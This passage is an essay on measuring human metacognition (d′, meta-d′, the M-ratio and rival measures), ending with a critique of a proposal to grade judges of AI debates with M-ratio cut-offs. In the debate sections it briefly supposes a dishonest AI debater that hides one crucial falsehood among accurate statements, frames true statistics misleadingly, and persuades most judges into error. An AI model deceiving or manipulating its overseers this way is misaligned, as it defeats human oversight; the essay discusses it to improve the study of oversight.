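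They also simulated people who made just 50 decisions each. The estimates of meta-d′ were biased, in a direction that depended on whom the researcher excluded. Excluding only people whose meta-d′ was impossible to calculate made the average too high. Excluding everyone with a hit or false alarm rate outside the range from 0.05 to 0.95 made it too low, by a larger amount. In an example with 300 decisions per person, the bias was roughly zero under either rule, and the stricter rule gave much less scattered estimates. A researcher with short sessions should therefore choose the exclusion rule before seeing the data.

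### Corrupting the ratings on purpose

Simulation results depend on assumptions about how people form confidence, so Rahnev tested 17 measures on ratings from real people. Five were meta-d′, AUROC2, gamma, phi, and the gap between average confidence in right and in wrong decisions. Dividing each of these by the value expected of an ideal observer gave five more, including the M-ratio, and subtracting that value gave another five. The last two came from explicit models of how confidence arises.

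The ratings came from six datasets in the Confidence Database, a public collection of experiments on confidence. All six used visual tasks with two possible answers. In one, 70 people each made 3,000 decisions over six days about whether a grid contained more Xs or more Os. Two others had 466 and 484 people but only 210 decisions per person. Rahnev left out people who were right less than 60% or more than 95% of the time, because their scores can be unstable. Many people who judge AI outputs would fall outside those limits.

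To check that the measures respond to worse metacognition, Rahnev altered the confidence ratings for a random 2, 4 or 6% of the decisions. He lowered confidence by one point if the decision was right and raised it by one point if it was wrong. In the Xs-and-Os dataset, the average meta-d′ fell from 1.14 to 0.98, 0.84 and 0.72. All 17 measures fell in this way, and Rahnev concluded that they are all valid. The test is undemanding, since any statistic that links confidence to correctness ought to pass it.

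The corruption test is more useful as a guide to precision. Rahnev compared each fall in score with the ordinary variation in a person's score between blocks of decisions. With blocks of 400 decisions, corrupting 2% of the ratings lowered scores by an average of 1.04 standard deviations. Moving just eight ratings by one point each, all in the direction that lowers the score, therefore had about as much effect as the ordinary variation between blocks. The fall was 0.50 standard deviations with blocks of 100 and 0.35 with blocks of 50. Sixteen of the measures were about equally precise, which suggests that the data limit precision and that a better formula won't remove that limit.

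### Dependence on d′

The table gives some of Rahnev's results in standard deviations. Higher scores mean better metacognition on every measure. The first column of figures compares easy with hard versions of a task. The second compares the same ratings recoded to show higher or lower confidence.

| Measure | Effect of an easier task | Effect of higher average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-d′ | +2.47 | +0.44 |
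| M-ratio | −0.18 | +0.27 |
| Meta-d′ − d′ | −0.58 | +0.43 |
| Gamma divided by expected gamma | −0.11 | 0.00 |
| Meta-noise | −0.29 | −0.21 |
| Meta-uncertainty | +0.06 | +0.27 |

Task difficulty has a very large effect on meta-d′. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ removes nearly all of this effect, with a slight overcorrection, while subtracting d′ overcorrects much more. The difference score is therefore not a fair way to compare a strong group of judges with a weak one. For very hard tasks, Rahnev suggests checking results with both the difference score and an uncorrected measure such as meta-d′, because difficulty affects them in opposite directions.

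Guggenmos had reached a similar conclusion with more people and a wider range of tasks. He first simulated observers whose confidence ratings contained metacognitive noise, random error that affects the rating but not the decision. At moderate levels of this noise, the M-ratio fell towards zero as d′ approached zero and declined slightly once d′ rose above about 2. Each estimate used 10,000 decisions, so small samples do not explain these declines.

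Guggenmos then analysed data from 6,912 people in the Confidence Database. An error in measuring d′ would by itself create a false link between d′ and the M-ratio, because d′ is the ratio's denominator. He avoided this by splitting each person's decisions into two interleaved halves and taking d′ from one half and the M-ratio from the other. The M-ratio fell by about 0.08 for each extra unit of d′. Hierarchical estimates, like those from Fleming's HMeta-d, fell more steeply, by 0.19. The logarithm of the M-ratio showed no clear trend in the main analysis, though there was still a weak negative trend in a simpler analysis that pooled everyone.

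One possible cause is that the noise in the ratings stays the same while the noise in the evidence shrinks. As a judge's evidence improves, a larger share of her total error arises at the rating stage. Guggenmos cites an experiment by Bang and colleagues in which people practised a visual task over several days, and both their sensory noise and their metacognitive efficiency fell. If this explanation is right, judges' M-ratio could fall as they learn to spot AI errors, even if they still turn evidence into confidence as well as before. Skill and metacognition may also be truly related, in which case part of the trend isn't a measurement error.

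### Dependence on bias

Response bias is the tendency to give one verdict more often than the other. Rahnev found only one suitable dataset for testing its effects. Ten people judged which way a pattern was tilted, in seven conditions of 700 decisions each, while the experimenters varied the rewards for each answer and the odds of each tilt. Participants' decision criteria shifted a great deal, but none of the 17 measures changed significantly. With ten people and a two-point confidence scale, the result rules out only large effects. A reviewer who has learnt that 95% of an AI system's answers are correct may lean towards acceptance far more strongly than anyone in the experiment.

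Metacognitive bias is a bigger problem for the M-ratio. Rahnev tested for it with the same recoding he applied to phi and gamma. For instance, a researcher can reduce a four-point scale to three points by merging 1 with 2, which makes the person look less confident, or by merging 3 with 4, which makes them look more confident. A bias-free measure should give the same result both times. Shekhar and Rahnev introduced the method in 2021, and Xue and colleagues improved it the same year. By Rahnev's account, both groups found that the M-ratio depends on average confidence, and his own analysis confirmed this. In his three datasets, the M-ratio was 0.27 standard deviations higher with the more confident version of the ratings.

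This effect is small, but it could mislead researchers studying AI assistance. If an AI system's fluent explanations make judges more confident in everything, their M-ratio may rise slightly even though their confidence is no better a guide to errors than before. Katyal and Fleming, who regard the M-ratio as the gold standard, list this among its known problems.

### Easy and hard items together

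Rahnev and Fleming (2019), in *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability*, use an extreme case to show why mixing easy and hard items distorts the scores. Suppose half the images in an experiment are invisible and half are perfectly clear. A participant guesses at the invisible images and gets 50% of them right. She gets all the clear ones right, so her overall accuracy is 75%. She gives low confidence to the invisible images and high confidence to the clear ones, so none of her errors gets a high rating. Another participant, who reaches 75% on images of uniform, middling clarity, has no obvious difference between images to guide her confidence and will make some confident errors.

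Milder mixtures of easy and hard outputs can also raise the M-ratio. Suppose an ideal observer reviews equal numbers of easy outputs, with a d′ of 4, and hard ones, with a d′ of 0.4. She is right on 98% of the easy outputs and 58% of the hard ones, and she gives high confidence when the evidence is more than one standard deviation from her criterion. Her M-ratio is 1 for each set separately. For the whole batch, her d′ is 1.53, and she is highly confident in 68% of her right verdicts and 26% of her wrong ones. If the outputs were uniformly difficult, an ideal observer with the same d′ and the same rate of high confidence in right verdicts would be highly confident in 32% of wrong ones. Her meta-d′ is therefore 1.78 and her M-ratio is 1.16. A judge who loses evidence between verdict and rating could therefore score 1 on this batch and appear to lose none.

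Rahnev and Fleming measured how mixing difficulty levels affects the M-ratio, using data from 31 people who judged which of two displays contained a patch of higher contrast. The experiment had continually adjusted the contrast to keep each person right about 71% of the time, a common procedure that mixes difficulty levels. The M-ratio was 0.178 higher when they calculated it from all contrasts than when they used only each person's most frequent contrast, although d′ was about the same. The result held when they used equal numbers of decisions. The increase was largest for people who had seen the widest range of contrasts. In a later correction, they wrote that metacognitive noise had probably contributed to the rise in the M-ratio, but not to the rise in meta-d′.

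Difficulty varied less in that experiment than it does across the AI outputs a reviewer sees in a day. Rahnev and Fleming add that lapses of attention and gradual learning probably inflate scores too, because they also make some decisions harder than others. An M-ratio of 1 from a varied batch is therefore weak evidence of ideal metacognition. Comparing the M-ratios of two judges who reviewed different batches is valid only if the batches had a similar spread of difficulty. The comparison is fairer if both reviewed the same outputs, though an output that is hard for one may be easy for the other.

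### Does a judge get the same score twice?

Researchers check the reliability of a score in two ways. Split-half reliability is the correlation, across people, between scores from two halves of the same session, such as the odd-numbered and even-numbered decisions. Test–retest reliability is the correlation between scores from different days. A correlation of 1 means that people keep exactly the same relative positions, and 0 means that the first score does nothing to predict the second. Rahnev calculated both:

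| Decisions per person | Split-half, average of all 17 measures | Test–retest, M-ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| 200 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 400 | 0.97 | 0.42 |

With 100 or more decisions, the M-ratio's split-half reliability was close to the averages. The test–retest figures come only from the Xs-and-Os dataset, but Rahnev notes that Kopcanova and colleagues also found low values for the M-ratio, in 25 people. Meta-d′, AUROC2, gamma, phi and the gap in average confidence were more stable from day to day, but that may be only because they depend on d′, whose test–retest reliability was 0.84 with 400 decisions.

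The two columns are hard to reconcile. The split-half correlation of 0.86 at 100 decisions suggests that the scores contain little noise for extra decisions to remove. If so, going from 100 to 400 decisions should have raised the test–retest correlation from 0.23 to about 0.27, but it rose to 0.42. Perhaps people's metacognition drifts within a session, and the odd and even halves agree because neighbouring decisions fall in the same good or bad spell. The gap may also arise partly because one column uses three datasets and the other uses one.

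Guggenmos obtained much lower split-half correlations. He called them test–retest correlations, but the two sets of decisions came from the same sessions. With fewer than 400 decisions per half, the correlation for the M-ratio was at most about 0.6. The average person's score in one half was no closer to their own score in the other half than to the average of the whole group. The correlation was around 0.7 with 400 to 600 decisions and 0.85 with 600 to 800. Rahnev attributes the difference to the many studies in the Confidence Database that mix several conditions. That may explain part of the difference, but Guggenmos's simulations, which held average performance at a set level, also gave only about 0.8 with 400 to 600 decisions at 80% accuracy. Guggenmos's figures are the safer basis for anyone planning to score individuals.

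Accuracy matters as much as the number of decisions. In the same simulations, 250 decisions at 60% accuracy gave a correlation of 0.2, and it took about 1,000 to reach 0.6. Guggenmos therefore recommends tasks on which people are right about 80% of the time, with at least 400 decisions per person. Extreme M-ratios are also more common when people make fewer decisions. Among people with at least 400 decisions and a d′ above 0.5, 2.4% had a negative M-ratio and 4% had one above 1.5. In studies with fewer than 200 decisions per person, 4% had a negative M-ratio and 10% had one above 1.5.

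How studies collect the ratings may also matter. The average correlation was 0.83 in studies where people gave the decision and the confidence rating in a single response, and 0.51 where they gave the rating afterwards. These were different studies, so other differences in their designs could explain the gap. A combined response also leaves people no time to reconsider between the decision and the rating.

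### Rival measures

Shekhar and Rahnev proposed meta-noise as an alternative to the M-ratio. In their model, a judge rates confidence by comparing the evidence with confidence criteria, as in signal detection theory, but the criteria vary randomly from one decision to the next. Meta-noise is the size of this variation. The criteria follow a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve that spreads out more the further its centre lies from zero. Ratings that require strong evidence are therefore noisier than ratings that require little, which could explain why the M-ratio rises when people give high ratings freely.

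Boundy-Singer and colleagues' model, CASANDRE, places the noise elsewhere. *Computational characterization of metacognitive ability in subjective decision-making* (2025), a later application of the model, gives its central formula:

confidence = (evidence − criterion) / estimated uncertainty

A judge should feel less sure of a given amount of evidence if her readings are generally unreliable. In the model, she therefore divides the amount of evidence by her own estimate of that unreliability. Meta-uncertainty measures how much this estimate fluctuates. A judge with high meta-uncertainty sometimes trusts poor evidence and sometimes doubts good evidence.

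Both models can combine several difficulty levels into one score, which would suit AI review if the researcher knows which outputs belong to which level. But neither meta-noise nor meta-uncertainty can fall below zero, so they can't represent a judge whose M-ratio exceeds 1 because she noticed something after giving her verdict. Meta-uncertainty was only a little over half as precise as the other measures in Rahnev's corruption test, and its creators warned against using it with few decisions.

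A more basic problem is that the two scores are barely correlated across people, at 0.15, 0.03 and 0.06 in three datasets. If both measured a general ability to judge one's own decisions, people who did badly on one should tend to do badly on the other. The noise parameter in a third model of noisy confidence, from *Reverse engineering of metacognition* (2022), is more closely related to the M-ratio. It tracked the M-ratio closely in simulated data, and in real data the correlation was −0.48.

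Information theory offers measures that need no bell curves and no model of the judge. Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, proposes meta-I, the amount by which confidence ratings reduce uncertainty about whether decisions are right:

meta-I = H(accuracy) − H(accuracy, given confidence)

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, which is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. The judge in the earlier example was right on 320 of 400 outputs, so before we see her ratings, the uncertainty about any one verdict is 0.722 bits. Her highly confident verdicts were right 86% of the time and the others 71%, so once we know her ratings, the average uncertainty is 0.698 bits. Her meta-I is the difference, 0.024 bits. An ideal observer with her d′ and her rate of high confidence when right would have a meta-I of 0.074 bits. Her meta-I is about a third of that ideal,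 while her M-ratio is 0.57, so percentages from the two approaches are not interchangeable.

Dayan's main criticism of the M-ratio is that it does not account for the extra information in finer ratings. Someone who can tell an 82% chance of being right from an 88% chance conveys more than someone who uses one rating for both, and therefore has a higher meta-I. This also means that meta-I scores from a four-point and a ten-point scale are not directly comparable. Meta-I does not depend on the order of the ratings, so a judge who was reliably more confident when wrong would have the same meta-I as one who was equally reliably more confident when right.

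Fitousi (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency*, tested related measures on a task that resembles some AI review. In two experiments with 70 people each, participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person, then rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The information measures correlated moderately with the M-ratio, at 0.53 or higher in the first experiment and 0.68 or higher in the second. Fitousi also reports that the information measures were significantly above zero, and concludes that people know something about when they are right. But these measures can't be negative, and in small samples even random ratings give positive values. With 100 decisions and a four-point scale, random ratings would produce a meta-I of about 0.02 bits on average, which is nearly as high as the value for the judge above.

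The standard M-ratio also performed badly in that study. Participants made 336 decisions in the first experiment and 160 in the second, which was harder. The mean M-ratio was 1.44 in the first and 2.83 in the second, with a standard deviation of 3.25 in the second. Fitousi suspects that the second experiment's results reflect its small number of decisions. He also excluded five people from each experiment because their meta-d′ was negative, which removed low scores but kept high ones, and the pairs of photographs varied in difficulty. The second mean is therefore not good evidence that people have nearly three times the ideal metacognitive efficiency with faces.

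Rahnev concludes that no other measure is clearly better than the M-ratio. He rates meta-noise and the corrected versions of gamma and phi as about equal to it, and every other measure he compared as worse on at least one important test. He recommends the M-ratio as the default, with meta-noise as a check when average confidence differs between conditions, because confidence biases the two in opposite directions. He had no obvious motive to favour the M-ratio, since he helped to develop meta-noise and expects measures of that kind to replace the M-ratio eventually. His comparison did not include the information measures.

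Response times can also provide information about people's accuracy that their confidence ratings don't. *Response Time as a Proxy for Decision Confidence* (2026) re-analysed 16 datasets with 536 people, whose d′ averaged 1.23. Meta-d′ averaged 0.95 when calculated from confidence ratings, 0.63 from response times and 1.08 from both together. When people judge AI outputs, response time also depends on the length of the text, so it may help less.

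### A dispute about the algorithm

A more serious criticism is that the standard algorithm for calculating meta-d′ is correct only when meta-d′ equals d′. Goertz, Koblinger and Fiser (2024) argue this in *New look at computing meta-d’ for confidence judgements*, a poster at the 2024 meeting of the Vision Sciences Society. They built a model in which the confidence stage adds noise to the evidence used for the decision or removes noise from it. By their calculation, when d′ is 1.16 and the true meta-d′ differs from it by 10%, the algorithm can report a difference of as much as 30%. They say this calls into question the logic of the M-ratio, and they offer a corrected algorithm.

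The source is a conference abstract without derivations, so readers can't use it to check the 30% figure. The general point is plausible, since Maniscalco and Lau's simulation of noisy ratings gave a meta-d′ of 1.07, well below the d′ of 1.41 that decisions based on the same noisy evidence would have had. The 1.07 is correct as the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the ratings, but it is too low as an estimate of the quality of the evidence behind them.

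### Scoring one judge and comparing groups

These results make the M-ratio a poor basis for decisions about individuals. For the judge with 400 verdicts and an M-ratio of 0.57, the usual formulas for sampling error give a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.9. With 100 verdicts in the same proportions, the interval would run from about zero to 1.2. A scale with more than two confidence levels would narrow the interval somewhat. However, the interval covers only the chance variation in one set of verdicts, not changes in the judge from day to day. Any cut-off for individual judges, including those proposed for AI debates, has to allow for both kinds of variation.

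Group averages are much steadier. Suppose 50 judges give 100 verdicts each on a task that isn't too hard, and their true M-ratios have a standard deviation of 0.3. The group's average would then be accurate to within about 0.12. Rahnev therefore recommends at least 100 decisions per person for comparing conditions within the same people, and at least 400 for studying differences between people. Low test–retest reliability is less of a problem when comparing conditions, because each person's scores are compared only with their own.

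Using larger groups does not remove the distortions from d′, average confidence and mixed difficulty, because these push everyone's score in the same direction. The safest way to compare two groups is to give both the same outputs, assign judges to groups at random, and report d′ and average confidence alongside the M-ratio. Even then, the condition that differs between the groups may change d′. For example, if an AI tool raises the judges' d′ from 1 to 2, we would expect the M-ratio to fall by about 0.08, based on the trend in Guggenmos's data, so a fall of that size would not be evidence that the tool had harmed their metacognition.

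It is also unclear whether the figures carry over to AI review. Someone checking a legal summary, for example, draws on memory, reading and reasoning as well as perception. All of Rahnev's data came from visual tasks, and he expects his results to apply to other kinds of judgement but has not shown that they do. *Metacognitive efficiency in learned value-based choice* (2026) notes that most work on measuring metacognitive ability concerns perception, and that there is still no suitable framework for choices people learn through reward.

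## Cut-offs proposed for judges of AI debates

In an AI debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge decides between them. Debate is meant to let people supervise AI systems that know more than they do, by having a second system point out the first one's errors. It fails if judges keep making the same kinds of mistake, and *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes this as a weak point of debate. Andreea Zaman's *Can We Trust the Judge?* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposed using d′ and meta-d′ to measure how well judges do.

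In Zaman's design, the judge uses a slider to rate how true she thinks each subclaim in the debate is, such as "the trial had no control group", then reports her confidence. At the end she picks a winner and rates her confidence in that choice too. Accepting a true subclaim counts as a hit and accepting a false one as a false alarm, so each judge gets her own d′, meta-d′ and M-ratio. Zaman found no earlier use of these measures in research on debate, where experiments had recorded only whether the judge's answer was correct.

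To calculate d′, a researcher has to turn the slider's position into a verdict, presumably by counting anything above the midpoint as "true". A judge who sets the slider at 55% and then reports high confidence may be sure that the subclaim is true or sure that the evidence is evenly balanced. Only the first is a type 2 judgement. Asking for a plain "true" or "false" before the confidence rating would remove the ambiguity.

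Zaman offers this scale for reading the M-ratio:

| M-ratio | Proposed reading |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | Optimal |
| About 0.8 | Good, "typical expert-level" |
| Below 0.5 | Poor, with confidence out of line with correctness |
| Below 0.4 | Possible sign of overconfidence, of being easily manipulated or of poor introspection |

The scale leaves the range between 0.5 and 0.8 undescribed. Zaman had no data from judges and cites no source for the cut-offs. The post cites Fleming and Lau for the measure, but they set no threshold beyond the ideal value of 1 and use 0.7 only to illustrate what 70% efficiency would mean. Zaman wrote the post for a job application and asked readers for criticism, so the numbers are best read as a first guess. The scale has problems even as a way to grade judges, apart from whether a low ratio can support any of the three diagnoses in the last row.

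### Calibration and percentages correct

The M-ratio depends on which verdicts get the higher ratings, not on how high the ratings are. A well-calibrated judge who added ten points to every rating would become overconfident but keep the same M-ratio. Zaman is therefore wrong to call the M-ratio a measure of calibration and to describe a judge with a high meta-d′ as one who is confident in her decisions.

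People who are overconfident can still tell fairly well when they are right. Lakhlifi, Kouzy and colleagues (2025), in *Physicians' metacognition in medical decision-making*, gave 52 doctors in France 60 short descriptions of patients with headaches. For each patient, the doctors decided whether investigation was urgent (needed within 24 hours) and marked their confidence on a line running from a random guess to certainty. On average they were overconfident, but their confidence still distinguished their right decisions from their wrong ones reasonably well. Judging them by calibration alone would have underrated their ability to assess their own decisions.

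The post also misstates what d′ means for accuracy. Zaman equates a d′ of 1 with about 75% correct and a d′ of 2 with about 84%, but these figures belong to different tasks. For a judge with no bias, the equations of signal detection theory give:

| d′ | One item at a time, "true" or "false": Φ(d′/2) | Choice between two items: Φ(d′/√2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 76% |
| 2 | 84% | 92% |

Choosing between two items is easier because the judge can compare a reading of each. The average difference between the readings is d′, while the noise in the difference is only √2 times the noise in a single reading. Judges in Zaman's design rate subclaims one at a time, so the middle column applies. If a team required a d′ of 1 because it believed this meant 75% correct, it would accept judges who get 31% of subclaims wrong. A judge needs a d′ of 1.35 to get 75% correct.

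### What ordinary adults score

A cut-off of 0.5 is reasonable only if people with normal metacognition rarely fall below it. Arbuzova, Maurer and Filevich (2022), in *Metacognitive Domains Are Not Aligned along a Dimension of Internal-External Information Source*, measured the M-ratios of forty adults in four tasks with about 180 decisions each. In one task, participants picked the brighter of two line drawings. In a memory task, they picked which of two drawings they had seen before. In the other two tasks, they swung an arm to throw a virtual ball, then chose which of two tilted bars matched the angle of their arm at release. They did one of these with a picture of the arm on the screen and the other without it.

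*No evidence of a Dunning-Kruger effect for face recognition ability* (Kusel, He and colleagues, 2025) used a task closer to judging subclaims. Participants saw one face at a time, decided whether they had seen it earlier in the experiment, and rated their confidence. They included 138 people with ordinary face recognition, 18 "super-recognisers" (who are exceptionally good at it), and 94 people with developmental prosopagnosia (a lifelong difficulty in recognising faces).

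The last column of the table estimates how many people in each group would count as poor on Zaman's scale if their scores followed a bell curve:

| Study and task | Mean M-ratio (standard deviation) | Estimated share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arbuzova and colleagues, brightness | 0.84 (0.46) | 23% |
| Arbuzova and colleagues, memory for drawings | 1.38 (0.34) | under 1% |
| Arbuzova and colleagues, arm angle, arm visible | 0.65 (0.53) | 39% |
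| Arbuzova and colleagues, arm angle, arm hidden | 0.66 (0.51) | 38% |
| Kusel and colleagues, ordinary face recognition | 0.91 (0.74) | 29% |
| Kusel and colleagues, super-recognisers | 0.93 (0.48) | 19% |
| Kusel and colleagues, prosopagnosia | 0.98 (0.72) | 25% |

Outside the memory task, between a fifth and two-fifths of people would count as poor. Some of the spread is sampling error rather than real differences between people, but debate judges' scores would contain sampling error too. The figures may even understate the share of poor scorers, because Arbuzova and colleagues left out anyone whose accuracy on a task was below 60% or above 80%, and anyone who gave high ratings to almost all or almost none of their right or wrong decisions. The degrees of freedom in their comparison of the tasks imply that only 19 of the 40 people had usable scores on all four. A debate project that applied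 the same rules might lose a large share of its judges.

The same people had M-ratios of 0.84 on brightness and 1.38 on memory, so the standard for a good score depends on the task. A judge with an M-ratio of 0.9 would be good on Zaman's scale and a little above average for brightness, but about 92% of people would score higher on the memory task. Arbuzova and colleagues suggest that people keep thinking about their memories after they have answered, as a debate judge might about an argument.

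Other studies have also found higher ratios for memory than for perception. *Domain-General and Domain-Specific Patterns of Activity Supporting Metacognition in Human Prefrontal Cortex* reports this for 24 people. The difference held for both shapes and words, so it doesn't seem to come from the materials. Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, also tested general knowledge, which is probably closer to judging factual subclaims. Their 181 students answered 40 two-choice questions, such as which painter is the main representative of Cubism. They also compared dots, remembered word pairs and did a working-memory task, making 40 decisions in each.

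Metacognitive efficiency was 0.79 higher for general knowledge than for dots. The model uses the logarithm of the M-ratio, and it isn't clear whether 0.79 is the difference between the ratios or between their logarithms. If it is the difference between logarithms, the ratio for general knowledge would be about 2.2 times the ratio for dots. Either way, a cut-off that suits one of these tasks would be badly wrong for the other.

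*Domain generality or specificity of metacognition in aging* (2025), a study of 443 people aged 18 to 79, found that metacognitive efficiency fell with age in a task of remembering recent material, rose with age in a general-knowledge task, and didn't change with age in a perception task. An older judge might therefore score better than a younger one when a debate depends on general knowledge, and worse when it depends on remembering what the debaters said in earlier rounds.

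### Whether experts score about 0.8

There is little evidence about what value is typical of experts. According to Lakhlifi and colleagues, researchers studying doctors' confidence have looked almost entirely at whether it is too high or too low and have neglected how well it separates right decisions from wrong ones. Studies of forensic specialists often address other questions. For example, *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* reports that, in both groups, more confident people tended to be more accurate. This finding compares people with each other, so a group could show the pattern even if no member was more confident on right decisions than on wrong ones.

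Existing results give no sign that experts have a characteristic M-ratio. Kusel and colleagues found no significant difference in M-ratio between super-recognisers, ordinary people and people with prosopagnosia, although the groups clearly differed in how well they recognised faces. With only 18 super-recognisers, the study could have missed a moderate difference. Lakhlifi and colleagues found little variation with doctors' seniority or specialty. This is roughly what we should expect, because dividing meta-d′ by d′ is meant to remove differences in skill. Practice may even lower the ratio, as it did in Bang and colleagues' experiment.

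Zaman's scale can give odd results when it is used to compare patients with healthy people. In *Metacognitive insight into cognitive performance in Huntington's disease gene carriers*, Hewitt, White and colleagues (2022) had people judge which of two circles contained more dots, 200 times each. Huntington's is an inherited disease that gradually damages the brain. The M-ratio was 0.68 for 29 healthy people, 0.82 for 19 carriers of the gene who did not yet have the movement symptoms used for diagnosis, and 0.79 for 10 people in the early stages of the disease. These differences were not statistically significant, but Zaman's scale would put both groups of carriers at about expert level and the healthy group below it.

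### How often a sound judge would fail

Sampling error alone can push a judge below a cut-off. Rahnev's corruption test can be used to estimate how often this happens. In his Xs-and-Os data, altering 2% of the ratings lowered meta-d′ by 0.16. Across measures, the average fall was 0.70 standard deviations for blocks of 200 decisions. If meta-d′ is about as precise as the average measure, its standard deviation for blocks of that size is 0.16 divided by 0.70, or about 0.23. The same calculation works for other block sizes, using the average fall for each.

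Now take a judge with a d′ of 1 and a true M-ratio of 0.8, the value that Zaman calls typical of experts. If errors follow a bell curve, and d′ has its own sampling error, her measured ratio would fall below the cut-offs about this often:

| Verdicts | Standard deviation of meta-d′ | M-ratio below 0.5 | M-ratio below 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.46 | 27% | 20% |
| 100 | 0.32 | 19% | 12% |
| 200 | 0.23 | 11% | 5% |
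| 400 | 0.15 | 4% | 1% |

These figures are rough, but they are large enough to matter. If 20 such judges gave 50 verdicts each, about four would score below 0.4 and be wrongly suspected of being overconfident or easily manipulated. Even with 100 verdicts, a judge whose true ratio is 0.68, the healthy average in Hewitt and colleagues' study, would score below 0.5 about 30% of the time. Conversely, a judge whose true ratio is 0.4 would score above 0.5 nearly 40% of the time with 100 verdicts. A lower d′ would make these errors more common. The table also doesn't account for day-to-day changes in a judge.

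Studies of experts often have fewer decisions than assumed in the table. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* describes an experiment in which 44 fingerprint experts each compared 24 pairs of prints. Lakhlifi and colleagues used 60 cases, more than any earlier study of doctors' confidence, and most of those earlier studies used fewer than ten.

Even 60 cases per doctor caused difficulties in the study by Lakhlifi and colleagues. Four doctors never called a non-urgent case urgent. A false alarm rate of zero makes d′ infinite, so the team entered one false alarm for each of them. With 30 non-urgent cases, this makes d′ about 0.3 lower than if they had entered half a false alarm. Another four doctors gave confidence ratings near the top of the scale for nearly every case, which leaves almost no variation from which to estimate meta-d′. Each of these four got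 at least 45 of the 60 cases right, so their high confidence may have been justified.

A hierarchical model like Fleming's HMeta-d works better with short sessions, but it doesn't make the cut-offs reliable. With 40 decisions per task, Mazancieux and colleagues found that people's metacognitive efficiency was correlated in five of the six possible pairs of tasks when they used a hierarchical model, but in only two when they fitted each person separately. In their simulations, the hierarchical model also came closer to the true correlations with 40 decisions, while the two methods did about equally well with 400. But a hierarchical model moves uncertain individual scores towards the group average, so fewer good judges would fail the cut-off and more poor judges would pass it.

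### Subclaims as trials

The proposal's main advantage is that it produces more data. If each debate contains eight subclaims, thirteen debates give 104 verdicts with confidence ratings, compared with 13 under the usual method. Judging subclaims also fits the theory of debate. In the designs that UK AISI discusses, an argument branches like a tree, and humans judge the claims at the ends of the branches. How well people judge those small claims, and whether they know when they have misjudged one, therefore directly affect whether the debate works.

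However, the 104 verdicts are not 104 independent pieces of evidence. A judge who has accepted a false premise will tend to accept the claims that follow from it, and to feel confident about them. If one debater asserts that a trial had a control group and the other denies it, the two subclaims test the same piece of knowledge, and counting both doubles the data without adding much information. Survey statisticians have a standard formula for the effective number of observations when they come in clusters:

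effective number = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here *n* is the total number of verdicts, *m* is the number per debate and ρ is the correlation between verdicts in the same debate. With 104 verdicts, eight per debate and a correlation of 0.2, the effective number of verdicts is 43. The formula is for averages and is only a rough guide for meta-d′. By this estimate, rating subclaims gives more than three times as much information as giving one verdict per debate, but the judge would need to rate about 240 subclaims, from 30 debates, to provide as much information as 100 independent verdicts.

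Subclaims also differ in difficulty, from checking a date to assessing a statistical argument. Mixing easy and hard items can inflate the M-ratio, so a fixed cut-off would be easier to meet in some debates than in others. Fleming and Lau suggest analysing each level of difficulty separately when the levels are known. Lakhlifi and colleagues could set the difficulty of their cases by varying the number of warning signs, but in a debate the AI systems choose what to assert. A researcher would therefore have to estimate difficulty afterwards, for instance from how many other judges got each subclaim right. Splitting 104 verdicts into three levels would leave about 35 in each.

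Another problem is that most subclaims may be true, since a dishonest debater can surround one crucial falsehood with accurate statements. Suppose only ten of 100 subclaims are false, and a judge accepts 80% of the true ones and three of the false ones. Her d′ is 1.37. If she had accepted only two false ones, it would have been 1.68. With a meta-d′ of 1.1 in both cases, her M-ratio would drop from 0.80 to 0.65 because she rejected one more false subclaim. Researchers could avoid this by selecting about equal numbers of true and false subclaims, but judges might then behave differently from judges of real debates.

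Finally, someone has to decide which subclaims are true. That is feasible for dates and figures but not for a statement such as "it would be unfair to break the promise", and Zaman's sample debate concerns moral reasoning. Lakhlifi and colleagues scored doctors' decisions against both official guidelines and the majority of the doctors, and the two answer keys hardly differed. But a majority key would be dangerous in a debate, because if a persuasive system misled most of the judges, their answers would count as right and those of the few who resisted would count as wrong.

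A true subclaim can also be misleading. Zaman defines hits and false alarms by truth but describes d′ as the ability to tell truthful subclaims from manipulative ones. "Nine in ten patients survive the operation" and "one in ten patients dies" are both true, and a debater can pick whichever helps its case. A judge who accepts either one scores a hit, so she could have an excellent d′ and an M-ratio of 1 on the subclaims even if their wording leads her to choose the wrong winner.

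Zaman's design also records which winner each judge picks, so researchers could check for this by testing whether judges with a higher d′ on subclaims choose the right winner more often. They could also see which subclaims misled people, and ask the judges what they had found suspicious, as Zaman suggests. Zaman is unsure whether measuring individual judges helps to align AI systems or is useful only for evaluating the quality of oversight. Evaluation places fewer demands on the data, because a team comparing which of two debate formats leaves judges better able to recognise their errors can average over many judges and needs no cut-off.

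## What a gap between d′ and meta-d′ can reveal

Averaging over many judges removes the need for a cut-off, but someone still has to decide what a low average means. In the proposal for AI debates, an M-ratio below 0.4 is a possible sign that a judge is overconfident, easily manipulated or poor at introspection. These problems need different remedies. If a judge is only overconfident, anyone with her record can correct her ratings, but correcting the ratings of a judge who falls for persuasive presentation won't stop her making the same errors. The signal detection model predicts how each problem would affect the ratio.

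### Overconfidence

A low M-ratio usually means that a judge makes more high-confidence errors than we would expect from her d′. The judge with 400 verdicts and an M-ratio of 0.57 was highly confident in 32 of her 80 errors, compared with about 18 for an ideal observer. This doesn't show that she is overconfident, because overconfidence means that average stated confidence is above accuracy, and meta-d′ is designed not to depend on that average.

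Suppose an ideal observer has the same d′ of 1.68 and is right 80% of the time. She says "95% sure" whenever her evidence lies more than 0.2 standard deviations from her criterion, and "60% sure" otherwise. The model gives these figures:

| Her rating | Share of all verdicts | Share of right verdicts | Share of wrong verdicts | How often she is right at this rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "95% sure" | 89% | 92% | 74% | 83% |
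| "60% sure" | 11% | 8% | 26% | 54% |

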